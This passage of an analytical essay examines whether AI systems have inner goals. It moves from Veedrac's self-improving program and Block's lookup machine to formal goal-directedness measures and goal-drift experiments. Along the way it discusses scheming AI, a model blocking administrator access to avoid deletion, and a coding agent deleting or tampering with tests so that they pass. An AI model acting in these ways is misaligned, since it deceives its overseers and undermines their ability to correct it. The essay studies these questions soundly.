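The ending relies on much more. The program reaches the model through a command that Veedrac calls a realistic fabrication, because the model has no information about how the builder runs it. The printed program also misspells a variable name, so each request for code would omit the idea the code should implement. Real programs contain many such errors, and something has to fix them faster than new ones appear. Veedrac supposes that further calls to the model would do this, and that only one branch of the program has to survive. Only experiments can show whether a given model is good enough.

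Unlike the wasp, the program in the story has its aim written in plain English at the start of every request. If someone changed "paperclips" to "staples" there, it would start collecting staples. The whole system therefore has an inner goal that its cleverest component lacks, much like the firm with a strategy document.

Even the component takes some account of outcomes. At the end of the essay, Veedrac grants that the model's choice of a program "embodied some core shards of consequentialism", since the model worked out what the program would lead to and how that bore on the answer. This is far from having a goal such as making paperclips, but it means that something in the network represented a result and affected what the model wrote.

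Readers questioned other parts of the set-up in the discussion under Veedrac's essay. Janus, the author of *Simulators*, argued that the model's planning is not confined to a single pass, because it can write a plan into its own text and continue from there. Veedrac replied that the model would also need a tendency to do so, which training on existing text hardly rewards. That was reasonable for a model trained only in that way, but reinforcement learning on long tasks now rewards this tendency. Another commenter, DPiepgrass, asked why a model with no conception of itself would suggest ways to coordinate the system it belongs to. Veedrac answered that the prompt describes the system, and a competent continuation has to reflect how such a system would make decisions, which is the role-play argument with a piece of software as the character.

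Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that agents have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan, much as Soares argued about long tasks. He also found the essay more like a story than an argument. Veedrac pointed out that the program in the story does get new actions from the model as it runs. But this makes the model's part in the agent larger, because a component that supplies each next step based on the last result is doing most of what people ordinarily call pursuing a goal.

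The essay's title stands for Veedrac's broader thesis that the danger lies in optimality, meaning how close an answer comes to the best possible one, and that agents are merely the handiest means of turning good answers into effects. A dog is an agent but poses little threat, while people acquired nuclear weapons and the knowledge to engineer viruses largely through research that had other purposes. When the builder forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests using a different one. The commenter Eli Tyre objected that many highly optimised results are harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom. Veedrac replied that such a result is safe because the range of possible answers is so narrow. This qualification is sensible, but it makes the thesis depend on how much freedom people give the model, which they can partly control.

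### A stored table and a search

It can be hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it represents its target. For example, a robot has to move one square at a time across a grid of 25 squares, from E1 to a target at A5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | | target |
| B | | wall | wall | wall | |
| C | | | | wall | |
| D | wall | wall | | wall | |
| E | start | | | wall | |

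A stored table can control the robot by giving a move for each square, such as right at E1, right at E2 and up at E3. A program that searches for a route can also control it. The program gives the number 1 to every open square next to the target, 2 to every open square next to those, and continues outwards until it reaches the robot, whose starting square gets 12. The robot then steps onto a neighbouring square with a lower number. Both methods take the robot from the start to the target in the same 12 moves, and they agree from every other open square too. An observer who watches the robot only in this layout can't tell which method it uses.

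If the target is moved to A1, the search program brings the robot there in 8 moves and stops. The table sends the robot over the new target and on to the empty corner at A5. If the target is then put back, the wall at E4 opened and the gap at B1 blocked, the program takes the robot along the bottom row and up the right-hand side, again in 8 moves. The table sends it to C1 and then repeatedly into the new wall, much as the wasp repeats her routine with the cricket.

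A bigger table could cope with these changes. One layout with one target takes 25 entries, and allowing any square to be the target takes 25 × 25 = 625. Since each square may be open or walled, there are 2²⁵ layouts, or about 34 million. A table for every layout, target and position would need

2²⁵ × 25 × 25 = 20,971,520,000

entries, or about 21 billion. Leaving out the cases that put the robot or the target inside a wall, or the robot already on the target, still leaves about 5 billion. The search program needs a few dozen lines of code for all of them.

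Success across many layouts is therefore evidence that a robot is not just looking up stored moves. If a table held a million of the 21 billion entries, a case picked at random would have about one chance in 21,000 of being among them. A robot that found its way through ten unfamiliar layouts would almost certainly be using something other than such a table. But the strength of this evidence depends on the size of the problem. At two bits per move, the full table takes up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, though the obvious way to fill it would be to run the search program for each entry. On a 10 by 10 grid, a full table would need about 10³⁴ entries, far more than any existing computer could hold.

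Showing that a system hasn't stored its solutions doesn't show that it searches for them, because a simple rule can sometimes succeed without doing either. A robot that always keeps its right side to a wall will get through many mazes without representing where the exit is. A tester could detect this rule by putting the target in open ground, away from any wall, where the robot would never reach it. Each such test rules out one alternative explanation, which the tester has to think of first.

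Neural networks do learn more than lookup tables. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers. The training set contained only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, but the networks also solved problems that were not in it. They must have learned some pattern in how numbers add. A similar result for tasks with varied targets would suggest that a network had learned some general way of reaching them, but it would not show which way.

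### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) took the stored table to its extreme to attack the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour with at least one side talking sense. They could keep the machine's replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the interrogator, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

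The machine has a sensible reply to everything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a man who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. Block thought a machine designed with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. He didn't require machines to think as people do, and argued that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent. He ruled out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up other people's answers.

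The example applies to goals as well as intelligence. If Aunt Bertha wants to end the conversation and get home, the machine will print hints, then excuses, then a firm goodbye, however the interrogator tries to keep her talking. The behaviour fits the goal perfectly, but it is odd to say that the machine wants to go home. This is a serious problem for the metaphysical claim that behaving like an agent is all there is to being one.

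Block's machine, which looks up replies prepared in advance, is much less of a problem for anyone who uses behaviour as evidence. Suppose the interrogator could choose from only a thousand remarks at each of ten turns. The programmers would have to prepare for 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations, and if they had been writing a trillion replies a second since the Big Bang, they would be less than halfway through. Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle, but a tester who meets a system that responds well to a wide range of new situations can be sure that it isn't one. A language model could still be relying partly on stored replies, because it has learned from a vast amount of text and a test that looks new may closely resemble something in it.

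*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, disputes Block's conclusion but agrees that the machine lacks intelligence. It argues that this lack shows in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in the nature of its processes. Block had already considered whether questions about this week's news would expose the machine, since nobody could have recorded the answers in advance. He replied that an intelligent castaway might know nothing of the past twenty-five years either. Defending the behavioural criterion in this way therefore requires a flaw in the machine's conversation that no intelligent speaker could share.

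### When outputs reveal planning

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, approaches the same problem from the study of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He counts a system as an agentic planner if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The system can use any algorithm, as long as it does something close enough to this for people to be justified in predicting its behaviour on that basis. AlphaZero qualifies, but a thermostat and a forest fire don't, even though a fire spreads robustly enough to satisfy many proposed definitions of agency.

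Carlsmith thought that a language model like GPT-3 might do something like planning as it generates text, but that the outputs people had seen "need not tell us directly" whether it does. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself qualify a model as a planner, because the model may not be producing the plan to promote any objective.

The grid example supports this caution for any small set of outputs, because a lookup table and a search can produce the same moves. But a tester can choose which outputs to collect, and can immediately tell the two apart by moving the target. There are also theorems about what an agent must contain if it succeeds across a wide enough range of tasks.

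By Carlsmith's standard, the full table of 21 billion entries seems to be close enough to planning, at least on that grid, because someone could predict the robot's every move by supposing that it plans a route to the target. The table also passes the usual test for an inner goal, because the target is one of its inputs and changing it changes the route. Block would presumably say that the table only repeats the results of somebody else's search. This disagreement doesn't affect predictions of what the robot does, but it would matter to someone deciding whether the robot deserves credit for finding its way.

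Carlsmith also allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans by itself. Veedrac's program could therefore qualify even if the model in it doesn't. Nor does he think that pointing out that a behaviour consists of simple reflexes settles anything. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex and planning a trip to New York isn't, but all complex thought consists of much simpler steps. On this view, the wasp and the traveller differ in how flexible their behaviour is and how rich a model of the world it draws on, and many animals fall somewhere between them.

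### Are inner goals real, separate things?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that goals exist as separate parts of a mind. Their essay responds to the claim that advanced AI systems are likely to scheme, which means pretending to share people's aims while waiting for a chance to pursue their own. One argument for this claim is that far more possible goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would predict that networks merely memorise their training data. If a network is trained on 992 sums, for example, far more functions get those sums right and others wrong than get every sum right. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI risk, replied that a proper count gives simple rules more weight, because they leave more details free to vary, and so doesn't predict memorisation.

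In their essay, Belrose and Pope argue against what they call goal realism, the view that goals come before behaviour and are fundamental to explaining it. Carlsmith had described a common picture of this kind, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal the slot contains. Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that talk of goals summarises the resulting behaviour. Belrose later described this as a fallback argument for readers who were not persuaded by their main objection to counting arguments.

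They argue that a goal slot is inefficient, because an engine that can serve any goal has to retain information that is useless for the current one and can't take shortcuts that work only for that one. This is true of a system with a single task. On the grid, 25 stored moves are enough if the walls and the target never change. But handling every layout and target takes either 21 billion stored moves or a short program with a slot for the target's position. Users give language models many different goals, so the pressure towards general machinery may be considerable. Training a network as a whole also doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, just as evolution selected whole animals and still produced separate organs such as hearts and livers.

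Belrose and Pope's best example is a hospital system that plans operations. A language model proposes *N* plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system adopts the plan with the lowest estimate. The system appears to have the goal of avoiding lawsuits, but the same classifier can produce completely different behaviour depending on *N*. Suppose that one in 10,000 proposals is to clean the operating room for ever and never operate, and that the classifier rates this plan safest of all. If *N* is 10, the system adopts the useless plan about once in a thousand cases. If *N* is 100,000, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. Belrose and Pope conclude that the "inner objective" only adjusts the tendencies of the model that makes the proposals. They doubt that even an enormous *N* would yield schemes such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling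 all surgery, because a classifier trained on past plans wouldn't give such schemes its lowest estimates.

The example shows why it is risky to infer a system's goal from one of its parts, but also why the parts matter. Someone who watched the version with *N* = 10 for a few weeks would probably never see the useless plan, and would have no reason to expect it from the larger version. The prediction comes from knowing how the proposals and the classifier interact. So if goals are just summaries of behaviour, a summary of past behaviour can miss what examining the system's internals would reveal.

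Belrose and Pope also discuss Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots that are usually flies. They deny that there has to be a precise answer, because evolution only needed frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet. They think training likewise only has to produce AI systems that behave well. But a system that behaves well in training may not do so when the situation changes. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that came up in the discussion of the essay, an agent learned a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The agent had learned to go right instead of going to the coin, which made a practical difference only when the coin was moved. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct this.

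Belrose and Pope can accommodate this result. In a footnote, they say that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, and a coin in a new place is such a situation. They concede that this argument isn't airtight, since someone might identify goals directly with brain states. There are many possible situations that no developer will think to test, and examining an agent's internal workings may be the only way to find out beforehand what it would do in them. Developers can use this method without believing that the agent stores its goal in one distinct place.

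Storing a goal in a distinct part of a system wouldn't make the goal stable. The route-searching program represents its target explicitly, but the target changes as soon as someone enters a new one.

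## Formal measures of goal-directedness and the limits of behavioural evidence

Counting the bits that a goal saves, as in the example of the bug-fixing coding agent, is a rough way to decide whether to ascribe the goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have made the behavioural criterion more exact, and some of them have also proved limits on what behaviour alone can reveal about an agent.

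### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining the same movements. A device description says directly which output follows each input, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names something that the system tries to maximise, and derives the actions from that. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and update them by Bayes' rule. If *A* is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, and *D* is the same for the device descriptions, then

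P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it picks each move according to the kind of square in front of it and the direction of its last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so it might follow any of 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error.

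| What the triangle does | Better explanation | How many times more probable it makes the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one | Agent, if goals may change | About 700 trillion |
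| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The triangle that changes balloons is the most relevant case for stable goals. If the observer assumes a single goal throughout, the evidence favours the device explanation by about a trillion to one. It favours the agent explanation only when the observer allows the goal to change occasionally. So a system can count as an agent by this standard without having a stable goal. The verdict also depends on which explanations the observer considers. The observer classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't one of the four goals it considered.

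Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, call their probability subjective, and make no claim about inner goals. One of their examples is a network in the Go program AlphaGo that plays well even without searching ahead. As with the chess program, "it wants to win" is much shorter than any mechanical description, so an observer has good reason to treat the network as an agent even though it only reacts to the board.

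### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They also point out that a single choice between two options takes so little to describe that citing a goal cannot shorten the description. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

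Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can head left or right over ice. It ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. By heading right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and by heading left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures change places, and a mouse that knows about the ice should head left in order to slide right. If it does, it is responding to what its actions bring about. A mouse with a mere habit of heading right would carry on as before.

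Further experiments can separate ends from means. If the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is. This would show that it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese.

Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They likewise count most systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents only together with their training process. That process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system is frozen and generally won't adapt.

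A language model's weights are frozen too, but it can respond to new information about its situation when that information is in its text. Suppose a coding agent learns from the documentation that a "clean" command, which used to delete temporary files, now deletes the whole project. If it stops using the command, it has adapted without retraining to a change in what its actions do. On the most natural reading of the definition, the whole system then counts as an agent for that task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for systems of this kind and calls the property functional agency because it doesn't require conscious experience.

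To run the test, an experimenter has to change what the actions do and make sure that the system can find out, since an agent that never reads the documentation would fail through ignorance. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way, which language models don't do. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent, where an observer might prefer a matter of degree.

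### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply the degrees. They start from Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified if it helps to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function, such as one that gives +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
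2. For every level of success that a system could achieve, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This allows for clumsy systems and assumes nothing about them beyond the goal.
3. Pick the level at which this behaviour best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare this prediction with one that treats every option as equally likely.

For a single decision, the behaviour in the second step takes the form

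P(*d*) = exp(β × U(*d*)) / Σ exp(β × U(*d*′)),

where U(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d*, the sum runs over all the options, and β says how reliably the system chooses what it prefers. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. The score is the average of log P(*d*) over what the system actually does, at the best value of β, minus the same average for random choice. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

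Suppose there are two options and a system chooses the target with probability *q*. The best-fitting β makes P equal to *q*, and the score becomes

*q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*) + log 2.

If the system always chooses the target, the first two terms are zero and the score is log 2, or about 0.693. If it chooses the target nine times in ten, they sum to −0.325 and the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If it chooses the target half the time, they sum to −log 2 and the score is 0.

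| How often the system chooses the target | Best-fitting β | Score in nats | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Unlimited | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| Nine times in ten | 1.10 | 0.37 | +0.37 |
| Eight times in ten | 0.69 | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One time in ten | −1.10 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Never | Unlimited, negative | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A system that reliably avoids the target therefore scores as high as one that reliably reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that the score measures how unlikely the system's results are to be accidental, and a mouse that never touches the cheese isn't moving at random. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance, as in the last column. The negative sign is useful when the target is, for instance, letting an operator switch the system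 off.

The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision, so long tasks can give stronger evidence. If a system makes ten independent two-way choices and picks the target every time, the total is 6.93 nats, which means the behaviour is about a thousand times more probable given the goal than by chance. If it picks the target nine times, the total is 3.68 nats and the factor is about 40. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because β halves.

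Language models complicate measurement further because their goals usually come from an instruction. An agent might fetch the cheese or avoid it, depending on which it is told to do. If the two instructions are equally common, the agent gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for wanting cheese. But if the utility function rewards following the instruction, it scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction in the target for such agents. Both scores are correct. The agent is perfectly goal-directed, but its only goal that lasts from one prompt to the next is to follow the prompt. The scores thus give an exact form to Christiano's objection that whoever writes the prompt controls what such a system wants.

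MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world, where an agent has to walk past a cliff in a wind that sometimes blows it towards the edge. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the reward the researchers had set. It scored 0.20 at 50% and almost nothing at 70%. The best possible agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but between 16 and 22 when the goal was two to four squares wide, because a wider target is easier to hit by accident. The score stayed above 30 when the algorithm searched for a utility function instead of being given one. The agent always walked to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

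One of their theorems helps in testing for long-term goals. If a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. A tester can therefore find signs of a long-term aim without waiting a week. But those signs don't prove that the aim is long-term, since an agent may care only about tomorrow.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their measure. Computing the score requires running different behaviours in the same environment, which may be impractical in large ones. The result also depends heavily on which variables the researcher picks, and the score may be misleadingly low if they leave out the one the system pursues. The triviality objection also applies here, because any system that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score for producing exactly the actions it produced.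 Scoring a language model on its own text would therefore tell us little. Finally, two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They direct much of their argument at MacDermott and colleagues.

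Rajcic and Søgaard start with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches eagerly looks no different from one that wanders. They think this makes the definition too permissive, since any behaviour would be optimal. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed toward the cheese".

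That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. A score of 0 means that this maze can't show whether the mouse wants cheese, and putting cheese in the maze would fix that. The same reply applies to another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, in which the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. They say that such problems could easily be addressed, and mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that separately estimates what an agent is able to do.

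Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, now or later, and might be just as happy with cream cheese. It may want cheese only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Adding a condition to any goal that fits the behaviour gives another goal that may fit equally well.

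A tester could distinguish two of these goals with a maze that has cheddar at one end and cream cheese at the other. Ten yes-or-no details give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible goals, but ten experiments are enough if each detail matters independently of the rest. Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show that the details may depend on each other. A mouse might want cheese with olives but not cheese on its own. If any combination of details can matter, the tester may have to try all 1,024 combinations. The list of details also has no natural end.

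For most purposes, an operator doesn't need to settle on a single description of a model's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the AI safety example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to the server it runs on. The operator needs to know whether it would do this on her company's servers under the conditions she expects. She can leave open whether it objects to all administrators or only to those who might delete it, until she is about to give access to someone who has no power to delete anything. The two descriptions then lead to different predictions, and she has to test which is right.

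Interacting agents pose a different problem. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a maze, each watching the other. If they are competing, the best move for one depends on how the other makes its decisions. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The method of MacDermott and colleagues treats everything outside the agent as an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

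A researcher can avoid much of this by fixing how the other mouse behaves and scoring the first one against it. But the result then holds only for that opponent, and an AI agent that negotiates with customers and other agents will meet many opponents who change their tactics in response. The objection therefore severely limits what anyone can calculate, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to calculate, just as the difficulty of forecasting next month's weather doesn't show that there is no fact about what it will be. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They write that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence that the thing is absent, though it might be evidence of a poor framework.

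They conclude that a score measures only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it. The best reply is that being relative to a framework doesn't make a measurement subjective. A train has one speed relative to the track and another relative to a passing car, and anyone with the right instruments will get the same figure for each. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the environment, the decisions, the utility function and the comparison with random choice will calculate the same score. They might disagree about which utility function to try, but someone worried about a particular harm has a good reason to choose one.

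Accepting this reply means giving up a single number for how goal-directed a system is in all circumstances, which people often want. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no such number is available. They also say that the measures aren't fundamentally misguided and that they can accept them as useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. That is close to what MacDermott and colleagues claim.

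Their own proposal is to run realistic simulations of many agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises and whether it persists. This seems sensible, but it doesn't avoid the problem of description. To say that behaviour persisted, an observer must say what stayed the same, which again means choosing between "it kept looking for cheese" and "it kept looking for food". They also concede that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for the agents.

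### What competence requires

Behaviour may reveal that a system has a predictive model of its environment, even if it can't settle which goal the system has. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such a model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

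The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see its state completely, that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input and acts without randomness. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent would.

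The main idea is to offer the agent choices that reveal what it expects. Suppose a lever releases a ball 70% of the time, and a robot's goal is either to press a red button and get at most *k* balls from 100 pulls, or to press a green button and get more than *k*. A competent robot presses green if *k* is 20 and red if *k* is 95, and it should switch at about 70. Someone who knows nothing about the lever can estimate how often it releases a ball by varying *k* and recording which button the robot presses.

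If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and a perfect agent, this limit is about 0.06. It rises only to 0.09 if the agent succeeds half as often as a perfect one. But at depth 2 the limit is 0.65 even for a perfect agent, which makes it almost uninformative. Richens and colleagues also prove that one cannot infer anything about these probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only goals its very next step will settle. Such an agent can act perfectly without a model of the world.

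The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The researchers could still recover a model of the environment that was accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes the assumptions of full observation and determinism and extends the result to less general agents. These changes bring the result closer to covering language models, which usually have only partial information about their surroundings and sample their words at random.

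The theorem is evidence that if a system is good at many kinds of long tasks, its behaviour carries information about how the world works. Ward had already suggested that it is more plausible to attribute beliefs and goals to a system that can adapt across many environments, because this ability points to a rich causal model of the world. Ward relied on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that cope with changes in their environment.

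But "contain" has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues show that the model can be worked out from the agent's choices, but say explicitly that they haven't shown the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table of stored moves would also contain a model in this sense if it covered enough goals, since anyone could reconstruct the environment from its entries. Block could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that his conversation machine is intelligent.

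The theorem also does not show whether an agent has goals of its own. The proof assumes that someone gives the agent a goal and that the agent pursues it, and derives the model from there. An agent that dropped each goal as soon as it received another would satisfy these assumptions. Competence at many goals is therefore evidence of knowledge, and if anything suggests that the system will take up whatever goal comes next.

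### Predicting conduct in new settings

Richens and colleagues point out that any two of behaviour, goals and a model of the world help to determine the third. A planner works out what to do from a goal and a model. An observer who knows the model and sees the behaviour can try to infer the goal. Their own method infers the model from the behaviour and the goal. Someone who sees only the behaviour is missing one of the two inputs that each of these inferences needs.

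Suppose a coding agent deletes a file of tests. It may want the remaining tests to pass and know that the deleted ones would fail, or it may want a tidy project and wrongly believe that the file is obsolete. Either combination of goal and belief explains the deletion, but the agent would respond differently under each if someone told it that the file is still in use. Even if an observer knows how the world works, she generally can't identify the goal from the best behaviour in one environment and has to see it in several.

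Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in a setting where nobody has observed it. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what it might do in the new setting. These bounds are a theoretical limit on how well anyone can predict such an agent from behavioural data alone.

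An example with invented numbers illustrates such a bound. An agent has never tampered with its tests in thousands of trials, but it lacked permission to edit them in every trial. In deployment, 90% of its tasks will be like the trials, and in the other 10% it will have permission. If it still never tampers in the familiar tasks, it will tamper in between 0% and 10% of all tasks. More trials of the old kind won't narrow that range, because the agent has no chance to tamper in them.

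The range is still informative because it rules out frequent tampering, and an operator who can accept 10% needs to know nothing more. Bellot and colleagues also accept that ascribing goals and beliefs can give reasonable predictions in novel situations, including ones where thorough safety tests are impractical. However, they assume more than Richens and colleagues prove. An agent may contain a model, in the sense that someone could extract one from its choices, without using that model to decide what to do. If it acts from habit instead, the bounds may not apply.

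Unless the remaining range is too small to worry about, Bellot and colleagues' result counts against the ambitious practical claim that nobody needs to look inside the agent. In the example, the operator can narrow the range by giving the agent permission to edit its tests in a safe copy of the project and watching what it does.

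## Experiments on persistence: does an assigned goal hold through a long task?

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of abandoning its goal at each step of a task, and never returns to the goal once it does. Its chance of still holding the goal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. This seems to be a strong reason to doubt that language models can manage long tasks, since even a very reliable model occasionally slips.

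The calculation assumes that there is no way back, however. Suppose the agent also has a probability of 0.05 of returning at each step it spends off course. The probability *p* that it is on course then settles where departures and returns balance:

0.001 × *p* = 0.05 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.05 / 0.051 ≈ 0.98.

| Chance of returning at each step off course | On course after 1,000 steps | On course after 10,000 steps | Average length of a lapse |
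|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Permanent |
| 0.001 | 57% | 50% | 1,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 91% | 91% | 100 steps |
| 0.05 | 98% | 98% | 20 steps |

All four agents are equally likely to slip while they are on course. Even the agent with the highest chance of returning leaves the goal at least once in the first 1,000 steps in about 63% of runs. A lapse can also do lasting harm. If an agent deletes a database while off course, returning to the goal doesn't restore the data. But an agent can be far from perfect and still stay on a long task, as long as something keeps bringing it back.

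A language-model agent may keep its goal simply because the network rereads the instruction at every step, so no part of the network has to store the goal between steps. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from later text, so the network cannot reread it. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the text, but the model loses track of what the goal applies to. For example, an agent told to refund the first of two customers might refund the second. Restoring a lost instruction fixes the first problem, but repeating an instruction that the model is already misapplying may not fix the second.

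Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether models tend to return to an assigned goal after drifting from it in short conversations. They had three fairly small open models play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a set goal, and compared the models' next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for sticking to the goal. The gap levelled off instead of growing with each turn. Reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the level at which the gap settled, in one model from 20.4 to 17.6. They infer a restoring force from the fact that large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn, but this would also happen if the gap fluctuated at random around a fixed average. The results are good evidence that drift need not keep growing and that reminders help, but weaker evidence that a model corrects itself unprompted.

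### Ability and effort

An agent may fail at a task because it doesn't pursue the goal fully or because it lacks an ability that the task requires. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model on each part of a task alone. From these results they calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. If *R* is the model's actual average result, *R*₀ the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* the calculated result with full use of its abilities, the score is

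(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks in a simulated world. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. With four blocks of between 5 and 10 cm, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair is 17 cm. Suppose, with invented results, that a model measures well enough when measuring is tested on its own to reach an average of 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its towers are 1.2 cm taller than a random pair, out of the 1.8 cm its measuring ability allows, so its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. It would get the full score of 1 at 16.8 cm, even though a model that measured better could build higher.

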